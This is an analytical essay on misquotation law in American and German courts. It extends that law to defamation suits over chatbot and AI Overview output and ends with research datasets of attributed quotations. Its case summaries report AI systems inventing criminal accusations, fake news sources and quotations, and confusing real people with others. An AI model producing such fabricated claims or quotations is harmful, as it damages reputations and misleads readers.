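| Anna Freud and the head of the archives saw Masson as "an intellectual gigolo" | They saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", too junior for them to be seen with | A jury could find a material difference, because the phrase suggests selling one's integrity |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | He called Freud's library "priceless", and elsewhere talked of great parties there and of passing women on to another analyst | A closer question, but one for a jury |
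| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his family's roots | No material change |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile at the end of a lecture | He had said it because "it was true" | Material difference |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He held a position that no other analyst held, and "it's me alone" | Material difference |
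| Asked to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing to do", he was "the wrong man" | He was also told that silence would save face and might get his job back | Material difference |

The boast about being the greatest analyst appeared in a passage that mixed Masson's real words with apparently invented ones. The passage ended with "Analysis stands or falls with me now", which Masson did say on tape. When Malcolm told him this was grandiose, he answered that it had "got nothing to do with me" and concerned his discoveries, but she left that answer out. The passage remained open to legal challenge even though its last sentence was genuine.

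The main fault in the quoted exchange about honour was that it left out the offer of possible reinstatement. This made Masson seem to be refusing only to behave honourably, when he had also been turning down a reward.

### Why the Court allowed some deliberate changes

Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, beyond correcting its grammar or syntax, has published a known falsehood and so acted with actual malice. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected this rule. Reporters who work from notes often knowingly reconstruct what someone said. Even with a tape, they have to add punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible. Kennedy saw no way for a court to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the words mean to a reasonable reader.

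He also relied on the purpose of libel law, which is to compensate people for damage to their reputations. An alteration that leaves the meaning intact, including anything conveyed by the speaker's manner, doesn't damage the speaker's reputation. A deliberate alteration therefore counts as a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". This test is far looser than AP's rule, which doesn't allow reporters even to correct grammar.

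But the Court rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Writers need that freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but Kennedy reasoned that readers of a direct quotation think they are getting the speaker's statement and not the writer's view of it. If the law protected interpretations in quotation marks, journalists could attribute to people words they never said, without fear of liability.

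A publisher also can't defend a false quotation by showing that what it asserts is true. Kennedy's example is John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were "more popular than Jesus Christ now". If a magazine had invented it, the quotation could have hurt Lennon's reputation however popular the Beatles were, because the harm would have come from his seeming to boast about it. Likewise, no jury had to decide whether Masson was the greatest living analyst.

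Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, disagreed with the material-change test. He argued that quotation marks assert that the person spoke the words inside them, so a reporter who knows the person didn't is knowingly stating a falsehood, even if the meaning is unchanged. Under the majority's rule, White complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He would have handled trivial misquotations by asking whether they were defamatory. If Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, a judge could dismiss the claim because nobody would think less of Masson for it.

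White has the better argument about notes, because a writer who can't remember the exact words can report them without quotation marks, as the Canadian Press requires. But the majority's test better protects ordinary editing. Under White's approach, every reporter who knowingly smoothed a sentence would have lost one defence before the case began. The two approaches differed more in reasoning than in results, since White would have decided only one of the six passages differently, the one about the name Moussaieff.

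Masson won the right to a trial but never won damages. According to the Free Speech Center's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, two juries heard the case, and the second found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

### A sermon about somebody else

Kennedy noted in passing that an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context. Judge Mary Schroeder applied that point to a television clip in *Price v. Stossel* (2010), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

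In March 2007 the ABC programme 20/20 broadcast a report on wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, said that the evangelist Frederick Price "boasts that", and the programme cut to Price saying, "I live in a 25-room mansion." Price then listed a $6 million yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary man who had great wealth but no spiritual fulfilment. ABC broadcast a correction and apology that May, and Price sued.

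The trial judge considered the clip substantially true because Price really was rich, and dismissed the claim. Price had a house worth $4.6 million, travelled in a jet owned by his church, drove a Rolls-Royce and had talked about his prosperity on other occasions.

Schroeder ruled that when a publisher presents something as a quotation, a court must instead compare its meaning as published with the meaning of the words as the speaker used them. Price had made no claim about his own wealth in the sermon, so the clip materially changed his meaning. She added that television made the change more serious because viewers could see and hear him say the words.

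Under her reasoning, a person's similar beliefs do not excuse a misquotation. A court applying *Price* to the Poilievre quotation in The New York Times would compare it with what he said, not with his general opinion of people who switch parties.

The decision didn't establish that ABC had defamed Price. ABC had challenged only the falsity element, so it didn't have to hand over evidence about its intentions. Schroeder expressed no view on intent or damages. Stossel said in the correction that the programme's makers had thought Price was talking about himself. If that was true, Price would have struggled to prove actual malice.

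### A shortened answer in the Senate

Alan Dershowitz lost for this reason. In January 2020, the retired Harvard law professor was defending Trump at his first impeachment trial when Senator Ted Cruz asked whether it mattered if there had been a quid pro quo, an exchange of favours. Dershowitz replied that such an exchange would be unlawful only "if the quo were in some way illegal". He then argued that a president can't be impeached for that kind of exchange if he acts to help his own re-election and believes this to be in the public interest. He contrasted this with a president who demands a million-dollar kickback, which he called "purely corrupt".

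CNN's commentators left out the limit Dershowitz had set. John Berman said that, on this view, a president who thinks his re-election will help America "can do anything, anything". Paul Begala wrote that the argument would make presidents "immune from every criminal act". Dershowitz said that CNN had omitted key parts of his answer to make him appear to say the opposite. He sued for $300 million, according to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million defamation suit against CNN*.

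Some of CNN's coverage was much fairer. A headline on its website reported him as arguing that "presidential quid pro quos aimed at reelection are not impeachable", which is close to his position. But "anything" goes too far, because he had just excluded illegal acts and kickbacks.

The appeals court did not decide whether CNN had misrepresented Dershowitz. Grant wrote that he had offered no evidence that anyone at CNN doubted its account, and the journalists all testified that they believed what they said. Dershowitz pointed to internal emails, including one in which a correspondent told the network's president that Dershowitz had "gone crazy", but Grant thought these showed that CNN's staff were sincere. She also rejected his argument that the commentators' similar wording proved collusion, because groupthink "is not the same thing as actual malice". CNN had broadcast his full answer and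 interviewed him twice afterwards, which made it hard to argue that it was hiding part of what he said.

Grant compared this with a case that CNN had lost in the same court. A CNN anchor had correctly reported that Twitter suspended the activist group Project Veritas for posting private information, but days later she said the reason was misinformation. A plaintiff can use that kind of contradiction to show that a publisher had reason to doubt what it said, but Dershowitz had no similar evidence.

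Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed with the result only because precedent required it. She wrote that CNN had defamed Dershowitz in any ordinary sense of the word, and that anyone could have checked its claims against the Senate transcript and video. But under the actual-malice rule, failing to make such an easy check is normally just negligence, so publishers have little legal reason to compare a politician's words with the transcript.

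Dershowitz asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Sullivan*, and on 29 June 2026 it declined to hear the case. Justice Clarence Thomas (2026), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*. Thomas argued that the actual-malice rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the country's founders thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than other people. The National Constitution Center's headline, *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*, overstates what happened, because the Court left the rule in place without ruling on whether it is correct.

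### Two parts of one speech

In a pending case, Trump is suing the BBC for defamation over a documentary that spliced together parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, given before his supporters stormed the US Capitol. The 12-second clip joined remarks made nearly 55 minutes apart, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). The BBC has acknowledged that the splice made Trump seem to be directly urging violence, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). It apologised for the editing but denies defaming him.

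On 10 November 2026 a federal judge in Florida allowed the defamation claim to continue. He found that Trump had plausibly alleged actual malice, but he did not rule on the merits, and at this stage a judge generally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. Whoever cut the film must have known about the cut, but under *Masson* that knowledge isn't enough. Trump must also show that the edit materially changed his meaning and that the people responsible knew this or recklessly ignored it. In February another judge set a provisional trial date of 15 February 2027.

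### The German rule

German law starts from the speaker's right to decide how to present their own views. The main authority is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll* decision (1980), which arose from a television commentary about the novelist Heinrich Böll.

In November 1974 terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal. After a news report on the funeral, a commentator accused intellectuals of having prepared the ground for violence, naming only Böll. The commentator said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of pursuing terrorists "in a merciless hunt". Böll sued for 100,000 Deutschmarks, and an appeals court awarded him 40,000.

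The Federal High Court overturned the award. It accepted that the "dungheap" quotation was untrue but decided that the other two were accurate enough. It reasoned that Böll had expressed himself ambiguously, so a critic could quote him in any sense that an average reader or listener might defensibly take from his words. The speech behind the "ratlike rage" quotation had mainly been about the role of art in society.

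The Constitutional Court set that judgment aside. It ruled that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, and that a critic who interprets an ambiguous statement must make clear that this is an interpretation. The commentator could have done so "without effort or loss of time". The court also rejected deadlines and difficulty in verifying quotations as excuses, because quoting someone correctly is not an unreasonable burden.

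The German judges called a quotation a "particularly sharp weapon" because audiences take it as a fact, and the person quoted seems to testify against himself. Kennedy made a similar point in *Masson*, writing that a quotation in which someone condemns himself may carry more force than another person's criticism. Both courts also rejected nearly the same defence, that the quotation was a "defensible" interpretation of the speaker's words in the German case, or a "rational" one in the California case.

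American and German law differ on fault and on whose understanding of the words counts. In the United States, a public figure has to prove the publisher's state of mind. Under *Böll*, a false quotation can infringe a person's rights even if the critic made an honest mistake. American courts ask what the words convey to a reasonable reader, but the German court objected that this test replaces the speaker's view with somebody else's.

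German law gives a person a claim over a misquotation only if it harms their standing. Damages are harder to win than a finding that the quotation was wrong. The German Federal Constitutional Court sent Böll's case back to the lower court, which had to consider whether the interference was severe enough, or the fault grave enough, to justify damages.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2012), an order declining a complaint, shows that a critic can also make clear that they are interpreting someone's words without explicitly saying so. A former television newsreader made a tangled remark about motherhood and National Socialism at a book launch. The newspaper Hamburger Abendblatt reported her as saying that much in the Third Reich had been very bad, "for example Adolf Hitler", but that some things had been very good, such as its esteem for mothers. She argued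 that this was a false quotation, and two courts in Cologne agreed.

The Constitutional Court sided with the newspaper, which had won on appeal. The article was labelled as opinion, its tone was mocking throughout, and the disputed passage was a pointed summary, not presented as a verbatim quotation. Readers could tell that they were reading the journalist's interpretation. An AI assistant that summarises a politician's words in an even, factual tone gives readers no such hint, so it would need to say outright that it is interpreting.

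### One remark in two countries

In an invented example, an education minister tells a public meeting, "I know what village schools cost, and I know what they're worth." She means they are worth the money. A newspaper quotes her as saying that village schools "aren't worth what they cost", which damages her reputation with voters. The likely legal outcome depends on how the misquotation came about.

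| What the newspaper did | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Printed her real words with "they're" changed to "they are" | No claim, since the meaning is the same | No claim, since nothing harms her standing |
| Printed the false quotation because the reporter honestly misheard her | She probably loses for lack of actual malice | She probably has a claim to stop the newspaper repeating it, but may not get damages |
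| Reworded her remark on purpose to make it clearer, and kept the quotation marks | A jury may have to decide whether the meaning changed materially | She probably has a claim, because the newspaper presented its interpretation as her words |
| Wrote, without quotation marks, "We take her to mean that the schools aren't worth the cost" | Probably no claim | Probably no claim, since the interpretation is marked |

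The deliberate rewording is the hardest case. If an American jury decides that a reasonable listener would have understood the minister to be criticising the schools, it could find no material change, and she would lose even though she meant the opposite. White would have considered knowingly using false words enough to show malice and left the jury to decide whether they were defamatory. A German court could accept that her remark was ambiguous and still object to the quotation marks around the new wording.

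An honest mistake is easier to judge, but the two legal systems differ more in how they treat it. The American minister would probably lose, however badly the newspaper misquoted her. Her case is stronger if she sends the newspaper a recording and it prints the quotation again, because it then has a reason to doubt its version. When Knopf published Malcolm's book, it knew that Masson disputed her article, but the U.S. Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether Knopf could be liable.

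## Defamation cases over chatbot output

When an AI model makes a false claim about someone, no reporter or editor has written or approved it, so courts have to decide whose statement it is and whose knowledge counts. None of the six cases in the table is about an altered quotation or real words taken out of context, but a suit over a false quotation would raise the same questions.

| Case | What the AI output claimed | The facts | Kind of error | Latest known stage |
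|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | The lawsuit didn't mention him | Invention | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | An aerospace educator had gone to prison for plotting war against the United States | The prisoner was another man with almost the same name | Mixing up people | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar installer | The attorney general had sued other solar companies | Mixing up companies | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
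| Starbuck v. Google | 22 damaging claims about an activist, including sexual assault and a shooting | He says all are false, and Google doesn't contend that they are true | Alleged invention, with invented sources | Google lost its motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers were known for scams | The warnings concerned other firms | Mixing up companies | Injunction in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
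| A doctor v. Google (Aachen) | The doctor had a criminal conviction | The conviction belonged to another former professor | Mixing up people | Interim injunction, September 2026 |

### How the errors arose

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a firearms news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted into the chat. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a false summary in which the group's founder accused Walters of embezzling its money. Scott Shambaugh suspected that a similar failure produced the false quotations in Ars Technica.

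Microsoft's Bing combined mostly accurate facts about two men with similar names in its summary of Jeffery Battle. Battle is an Air Force veteran who teaches and writes about aerospace. Jeffrey Leon Battle pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Bing described the educator's career and then, after the word "however", the other man's prison sentence, as if they were the same person. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, so no court has decided whether the summary was libellous.

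Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of an AI answer with its sources. It quotes an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began "According to recent news reports" and stated that Wolf River was facing a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Google cited four sources. Two were the attorney general's April 2022 announcement, which listed ten parties to a solar lawsuit, and a local news story about the same case. Neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review. The complaint denies that these two contain the claims Google made, but not that they mention the company. The model may therefore have combined complaints about Wolf River with a lawsuit against its competitors.

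In other searches, one overview said the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 "along with other solar companies", and another listed it among solar lenders, though it doesn't lend money. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers told the company they had cancelled contracts because of what they found on Google.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one cancelled contract was worth $150,000. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who runs the blog, considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge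 returned the case to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court by almost two months. No court has yet ruled on whether the overviews were libellous.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over a larger number of statements that he says its chatbots invented. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They include claims that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says that the chatbots also invented the sources they cited. Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. She had to assume that his allegations were true when making that decision, so her opinion doesn't establish that the outputs appeared as he describes them.

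The two German cases involve mistaken identity. On 28 May 2026 a Munich trial court, LG München I (2026), ruled on AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews confirmed the suspicion, listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers how to respond. The first source they cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that in Aachen, a doctor and former professor found that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in longer texts, had attributed another professor's conviction and employment disputes to him.

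Four of the six errors therefore attached a real event to the wrong person or company. ChatGPT made a similar error when it attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's words to Volodymyr Zelensky.

### Whose statement it is

Google told the Munich court that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, as a search engine does. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in earlier cases that a search engine operator has to act on a result only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. The federal court reasoned that no company can check the whole web in advance, and that people couldn't use the web without search engines.

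The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. Google's model had organised and worded the material itself, and had included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. The overview also wasn't indispensable, because people could still navigate the web using a list of links. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) says the court treated the overview as "authorship rather than retrieval".

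The court's best argument was that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, as it argued, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some research to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm whose warning Google had cited, because the firm had never accused them of anything. An altered quotation often takes research to disprove, since it looks plausible until someone finds the transcript.

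Four days later, on 1 June, Berlin Regional Court II took what sounds like the opposite view of AI Overviews. It considered overviews that named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations, and ruled that Google wasn't using the trademarks itself. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two rulings as contradictory, while acknowledging that they answer different legal questions. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that they needn't conflict, which seems right. The Berlin overviews largely repeated what the search results contained, with a link for each statement, and the question in trademark law is whether a company is promoting its own goods, which Google wasn't doing because it doesn't sell perfume.

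News reports in June drew wider attention to the Munich ruling, and some gave it a June date. Google first said it was reviewing the decision, in a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the company would appeal. The judgment was not yet final at that point, but the Aachen court relied on it in September when it ruled against Google over AI Mode.

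In the United States, the dispute over who is speaking centres on Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues that the statute doesn't protect AI companies from libel suits over what their models write, because the companies' own software composes the words. He says this holds even though the models learned from other people's text, since human writers learn that way too.

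Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu reply in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 will probably protect the makers and hosts of chatbots in many cases. They concede that chatbots complicate the analysis but think broad protection is generally desirable. Their position is more convincing when a model copies a passage from a web page than when it writes a sentence that appears nowhere else. American courts have not settled the question. In Starbuck's case, Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to consider who the speaker was.

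### Disclaimers and belief

OpenAI won in Georgia partly because it warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the claim about Walters as fact. ChatGPT had displayed general warnings and a message that it couldn't open the link, and its output contradicted the passages Riehl had already pasted in. Cason also noted that Riehl didn't believe the accusation. He confirmed it was false within about an hour and a half and never published it.

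Google has made a similar argument, telling a federal judge in Chicago that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers that accompany them, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This appears to be the dispute covered in Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), in which a man says an overview described him as serving a life sentence for several murders.

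Volokh argues that a general disclaimer can't prevent liability. A newspaper can still commit libel even if it warns readers that a damaging rumour may be false, and AI companies promote their products as useful sources of information. In the Munich case, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone treated it as unreliable and opened every link.

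Volokh and the Munich court seem to have a more realistic view of readers than Google does. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, most people who had used AI for news trusted the answers, and a small general warning is unlikely to change that. But the disclaimer was only part of OpenAI's defense in Georgia. A reader who has just read in ChatGPT's output that it can't open a document has a specific reason to doubt its summary of that document.

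The law that applies determines whether a plaintiff must prove that someone believed the output. Google urged Adams to follow the Georgia ruling, which it described as a two-part test of whether a reasonable reader would be misled and whether the actual reader was. Adams replied that Delaware doesn't require proof of actual belief, only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers yet, because nothing before her established what they said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

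Starbuck has some evidence that people believed the chatbot's claims. He says that one person approached him convinced he had been at the Capitol riot, and that a woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true. His lawyer conceded that he will probably have to identify them later in the case.

Requiring that a reader actually believed the false claim makes sense in Walters's case, because the only reader was a journalist who checked the claim and dropped it, so Walters's reputation didn't suffer. The requirement makes less sense when a chatbot may have given the same false claim to many people. The person harmed has no way of finding those people, but the company may have records of the conversations.

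### How a company can have actual malice

CNN defeated Alan Dershowitz's claim of actual malice because its journalists testified that they believed what they had said. Nobody at an AI company normally reads an answer before the user does, so no employee can testify to having believed it. American law also requires the plaintiff to show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not just that the company as a whole behaved badly.

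Walters argued that OpenAI had acted recklessly by marketing ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invented things. Cason disagreed, finding no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think the answer Riehl received was probably false. This reading of the rule is sensible, because if knowing that a model makes mistakes amounted to actual malice, every false and damaging answer about a public figure would meet the standard. AI companies would then have less protection than newspapers, which also know that some of their stories will contain errors.

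Starbuck's allegations are more specific. He says that in December 2023 he posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, about false claims by Bard, the chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He complained on X again that month, and in July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. All 22 outputs in the suit came after the second letter. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes his claim that Google "sat back and did nothing".

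Google objected that Starbuck hadn't told the court what the letters said, and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the models. Both objections could matter later. If the letters complained about one false claim and Gemini then invented a different one, they are poor evidence that anyone knew about the second. Adams decided only that Starbuck might be able to prove his version. Under Delaware's standard, a case can proceed at this stage if success is possible, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence only when the case is decided.

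Starbuck cites the chatbot's own output as evidence of actual malice. He says it included admissions that Google's AI had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't accuse the chatbot of constantly lying about him and then rely on its statements. Adams wouldn't rule out that the chatbot had correctly described its own design. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, uses Adams's word "sensational" to describe this theory of actual malice.

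Google's objection is much more convincing than the admission. A language model doesn't usually have access to its maker's motives or to a count of its answers to other users, and it can invent a precise figure as easily as a biographical detail such as an ex-wife. Google's internal records would be far better evidence on both points, and Starbuck can now ask for them. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the ruling could leave Google liable for the results, but Starbuck first has to prove his claims.

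### What notice of an error changes

A complaint tells a company about a false statement it otherwise wouldn't know about. Walters never asked OpenAI to correct the claim about him, whereas Starbuck says he complained repeatedly. Volokh argues that once someone has told an AI company about a specific false statement, the company may be acting recklessly if it lets the model keep making it. He would expect the company to block the statement, even if it can't retrain the model each time. Adams noted that courts have treated a refusal to retract a falsehood as possible evidence of actual malice.

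Notice has a different role in Germany, because a court there can order a company to stop without finding it at fault. The Munich judges thought Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, but they didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained. Google had told the publishers that it couldn't handle complaints at the email address they used and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

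The Aachen case was simpler. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the error, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The court issued its order less than four weeks after his first complaint. It said Google could easily have checked the claim by putting his objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This check is not always reliable, since a model may also agree with objections that are wrong, but comparing the answer with its sources would also have worked.

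Correcting a chatbot's answer may not stop it from repeating the same false claims later. The Munich publishers searched eight days after their first complaint and got a similar overview. Google later argued that the offending text no longer appeared, and a newer overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still issued an injunction because nothing prevented the model from generating the old claims again. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

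A misquoted politician's notice to an AI company is probably most useful when it includes the recording or transcript. Google could say that it had no way to judge whether two companies were connected. An AI company that had received a transcript could hardly say the same about a quotation, because it could check the words against the transcript. The company would also have to stop the model from producing near copies of the misquotation, since a version with one word changed would be just as false.

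### Volokh on invented quotations

Volokh began writing about AI libel after testing the models himself. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about a man he identifies only as R.R., it wrote that the man had pleaded guilty to a federal crime and quoted a nonexistent Reuters report as support. Chatbots had invented similar claims about other people. In the best-known example, ChatGPT falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and quoted a Washington Post article that the newspaper never published.

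In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh argues that such quotations are a reason to doubt that disclaimers protect a company. A reader might be sceptical of a chatbot's own account but will reasonably give more weight to what looks like a verbatim passage from a major news organisation.

He also uses them to explain how an AI company could be negligent. American courts often decide whether a product is defective by asking whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. Most falsehoods are hard for software to detect, but a quotation is supposed to match existing text. A company could therefore have its software search for the words before displaying them, and remove the quotation or warn the user if it finds no match. A jury might decide that it was unreasonable to leave out this check.

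Volokh's theory would protect a private citizen such as R.R. better than a public figure such as Justin Trudeau. Private individuals only have to prove negligence and, usually, actual losses. A president or a minister has to prove actual malice, and a company that never thought of checking quotations was at most negligent. The theory could still help politicians indirectly, because a company that builds a quotation check for fear of private plaintiffs would probably run it on everyone's quotations.

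The proposal also doesn't cover some kinds of misquotation. A search for the exact words would find Svyrydenko's remark about a "balanced and fair" deal and might pass it as a quote from Zelensky. It would also pass "you're a very smart guy", since Trudeau did say it.

No court has yet tested the argument. Walters claimed OpenAI was negligent, but Cason found he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently. She was also impressed by OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. A plaintiff who could point to a working quotation check, and to a competitor that used one, would have a better case.

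### Publishers and data protection

News organisations have also complained that AI companies attribute invented text to them. The New York Times made this complaint in its December 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which is mainly about copyright. In one of its examples, a user asked Microsoft's Bing Chat for a particular paragraph of a Times article, and Bing Chat made one up, including quotations attributed to the media executive Moira Forbes. The Times says such answers weaken its trademarks by associating them with inaccurate information.

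Dow Jones and the New York Post made a similar claim against Perplexity in October 2024. According to their complaint, Perplexity answered a question about a Post article with two paragraphs from the article, followed by five that the Post hadn't published. This combination is more deceptive than pure invention because a reader who checks the opening will find that it matches. Janet Malcolm's article about Jeffrey Masson also mixed genuine and disputed words.

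Trademark law protects the newspaper's name, not the reputation of anyone quoted. If Bing Chat misquotes a politician and cites the Times as the source, the Times can object to the attribution even if the quote is harmless, but a trademark claim doesn't help the politician.

European data protection law may be broader. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, while correctly stating his home town and how many children he had.

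Neither complaint concerns a quotation, but a false quotation might also breach the accuracy rule, because words attributed to a named politician are information about that person. The politician wouldn't have to prove that the quotation was defamatory or that anyone at the company knew it was false. The rule protects only individuals, so the Munich judges didn't apply it to the two publishers. A government or a political party couldn't rely on it either.

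### How the tests might apply to a misquotation

Courts haven't applied the rules on altered quotations to an AI answer in any of these cases, so what follows is inference. The education minister in the earlier example said, "I know what village schools cost, and I know what they're worth". Suppose a chatbot quotes her as saying that village schools "aren't worth what they cost".

In the United States, the minister could probably show a material change in meaning, the test from *Masson*, but she would struggle to prove fault. Malcolm wrote the sentences that Masson disputed, so a jury could ask what Malcolm knew, but nobody at the chatbot company knew what the minister had said or that the model had changed it. If she sent the company a recording and the chatbot kept repeating the false version, her claim would be more like Starbuck's, with the advantage that the recording would make the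 error easy to confirm.

A company could also alter quotations by design. If its engineers told the model to improve the grammar of everything it quotes, they would know that it was printing words people hadn't said. Under *Masson*, that knowledge wouldn't be enough. The minister would still have to show that the engineers knew about the serious changes or ignored an obvious danger of them. Company tests showing that the model often reversed people's meaning would help her case more than the instruction would.

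Her case would probably be easier in a German court. The false sentence appears in no source, so under the Munich reasoning it is the company's own statement. Under *Böll*, an honest mistake would not protect the company from an order to stop. The company couldn't expect much help from freedom of opinion either, because according to The Decoder, the Munich court gave an AI system's opinions little weight on the grounds that they result from an algorithm and don't express anyone's conviction.

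Genuine quotations taken out of context are harder to classify. Suppose the minister had said, "My opponents think village schools are a waste of money, and they're wrong", and an AI Overview quoted only the words "village schools are a waste of money" as hers. The quotation would match her words exactly, but in *Price*, where the clip was also genuine, the court compared meanings, and that comparison would favour the minister.

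The company's best defence would be that it had only displayed a passage from someone else's page, as the Berlin court thought Google had done in the perfume case. That defence would be reasonable if the sentence was already cut short on that page and the overview made clear where the words came from. It would be weak if the page had the full sentence and the model showed only half of it.

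## Datasets of quotations and their speakers, sources and context

To measure how often AI models misquote people, researchers need thousands of quotations, each with its exact words, speaker, date, occasion and surrounding passage. They have built large collections from news articles, but nearly all of these leave out the original speech that the article reports.

### Five tasks

Suppose a newspaper article quotes the education minister as saying, "I know what village schools cost, and I know what they're worth." To check the quotation, a system has to find where it begins and ends, identify the speaker (the article may say only "she"), trace the remark to the public meeting where she made it, compare the wording with a recording, and judge whether the article includes enough context to show that she was defending the schools.

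The first two tasks, called quotation extraction and quotation attribution, require only the article, while the other three require the original speech. Most datasets cover only extraction and attribution, probably because labelling articles is much cheaper than finding recordings.

Even extracting quotations is harder than searching for quotation marks, because writers also put them around film titles and words they mean ironically, and indirect quotations have none.

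### Collections built from news articles

Pareti's *PARC 3.0* labels 19,712 attributions in Wall Street Journal articles. An attribution is anything a writer credits to someone else, including paraphrases and beliefs. In PARC, 14% of attributions are direct quotations, another 14% are partly in quotation marks, and 72% have no quotation marks. The labels mark the source, the content and the cue, which is the word or phrase that links them. Readers interpret the same words differently depending on whether the cue is "said", "suspects" or "joked".

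Annotators could also mark a "supplement", meaning anything else that helps readers interpret the attribution. In one sentence, the supplements are the audience (a group of Americans), the place (the US embassy) and the day (Wednesday). AI answers tend to lose these details. But annotators agreed much less on supplements (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on sources (0.91) or content (0.94). Pareti deliberately left the category loose to see what annotators would put in it, so the low score doesn't show that people can't label occasions reliably.

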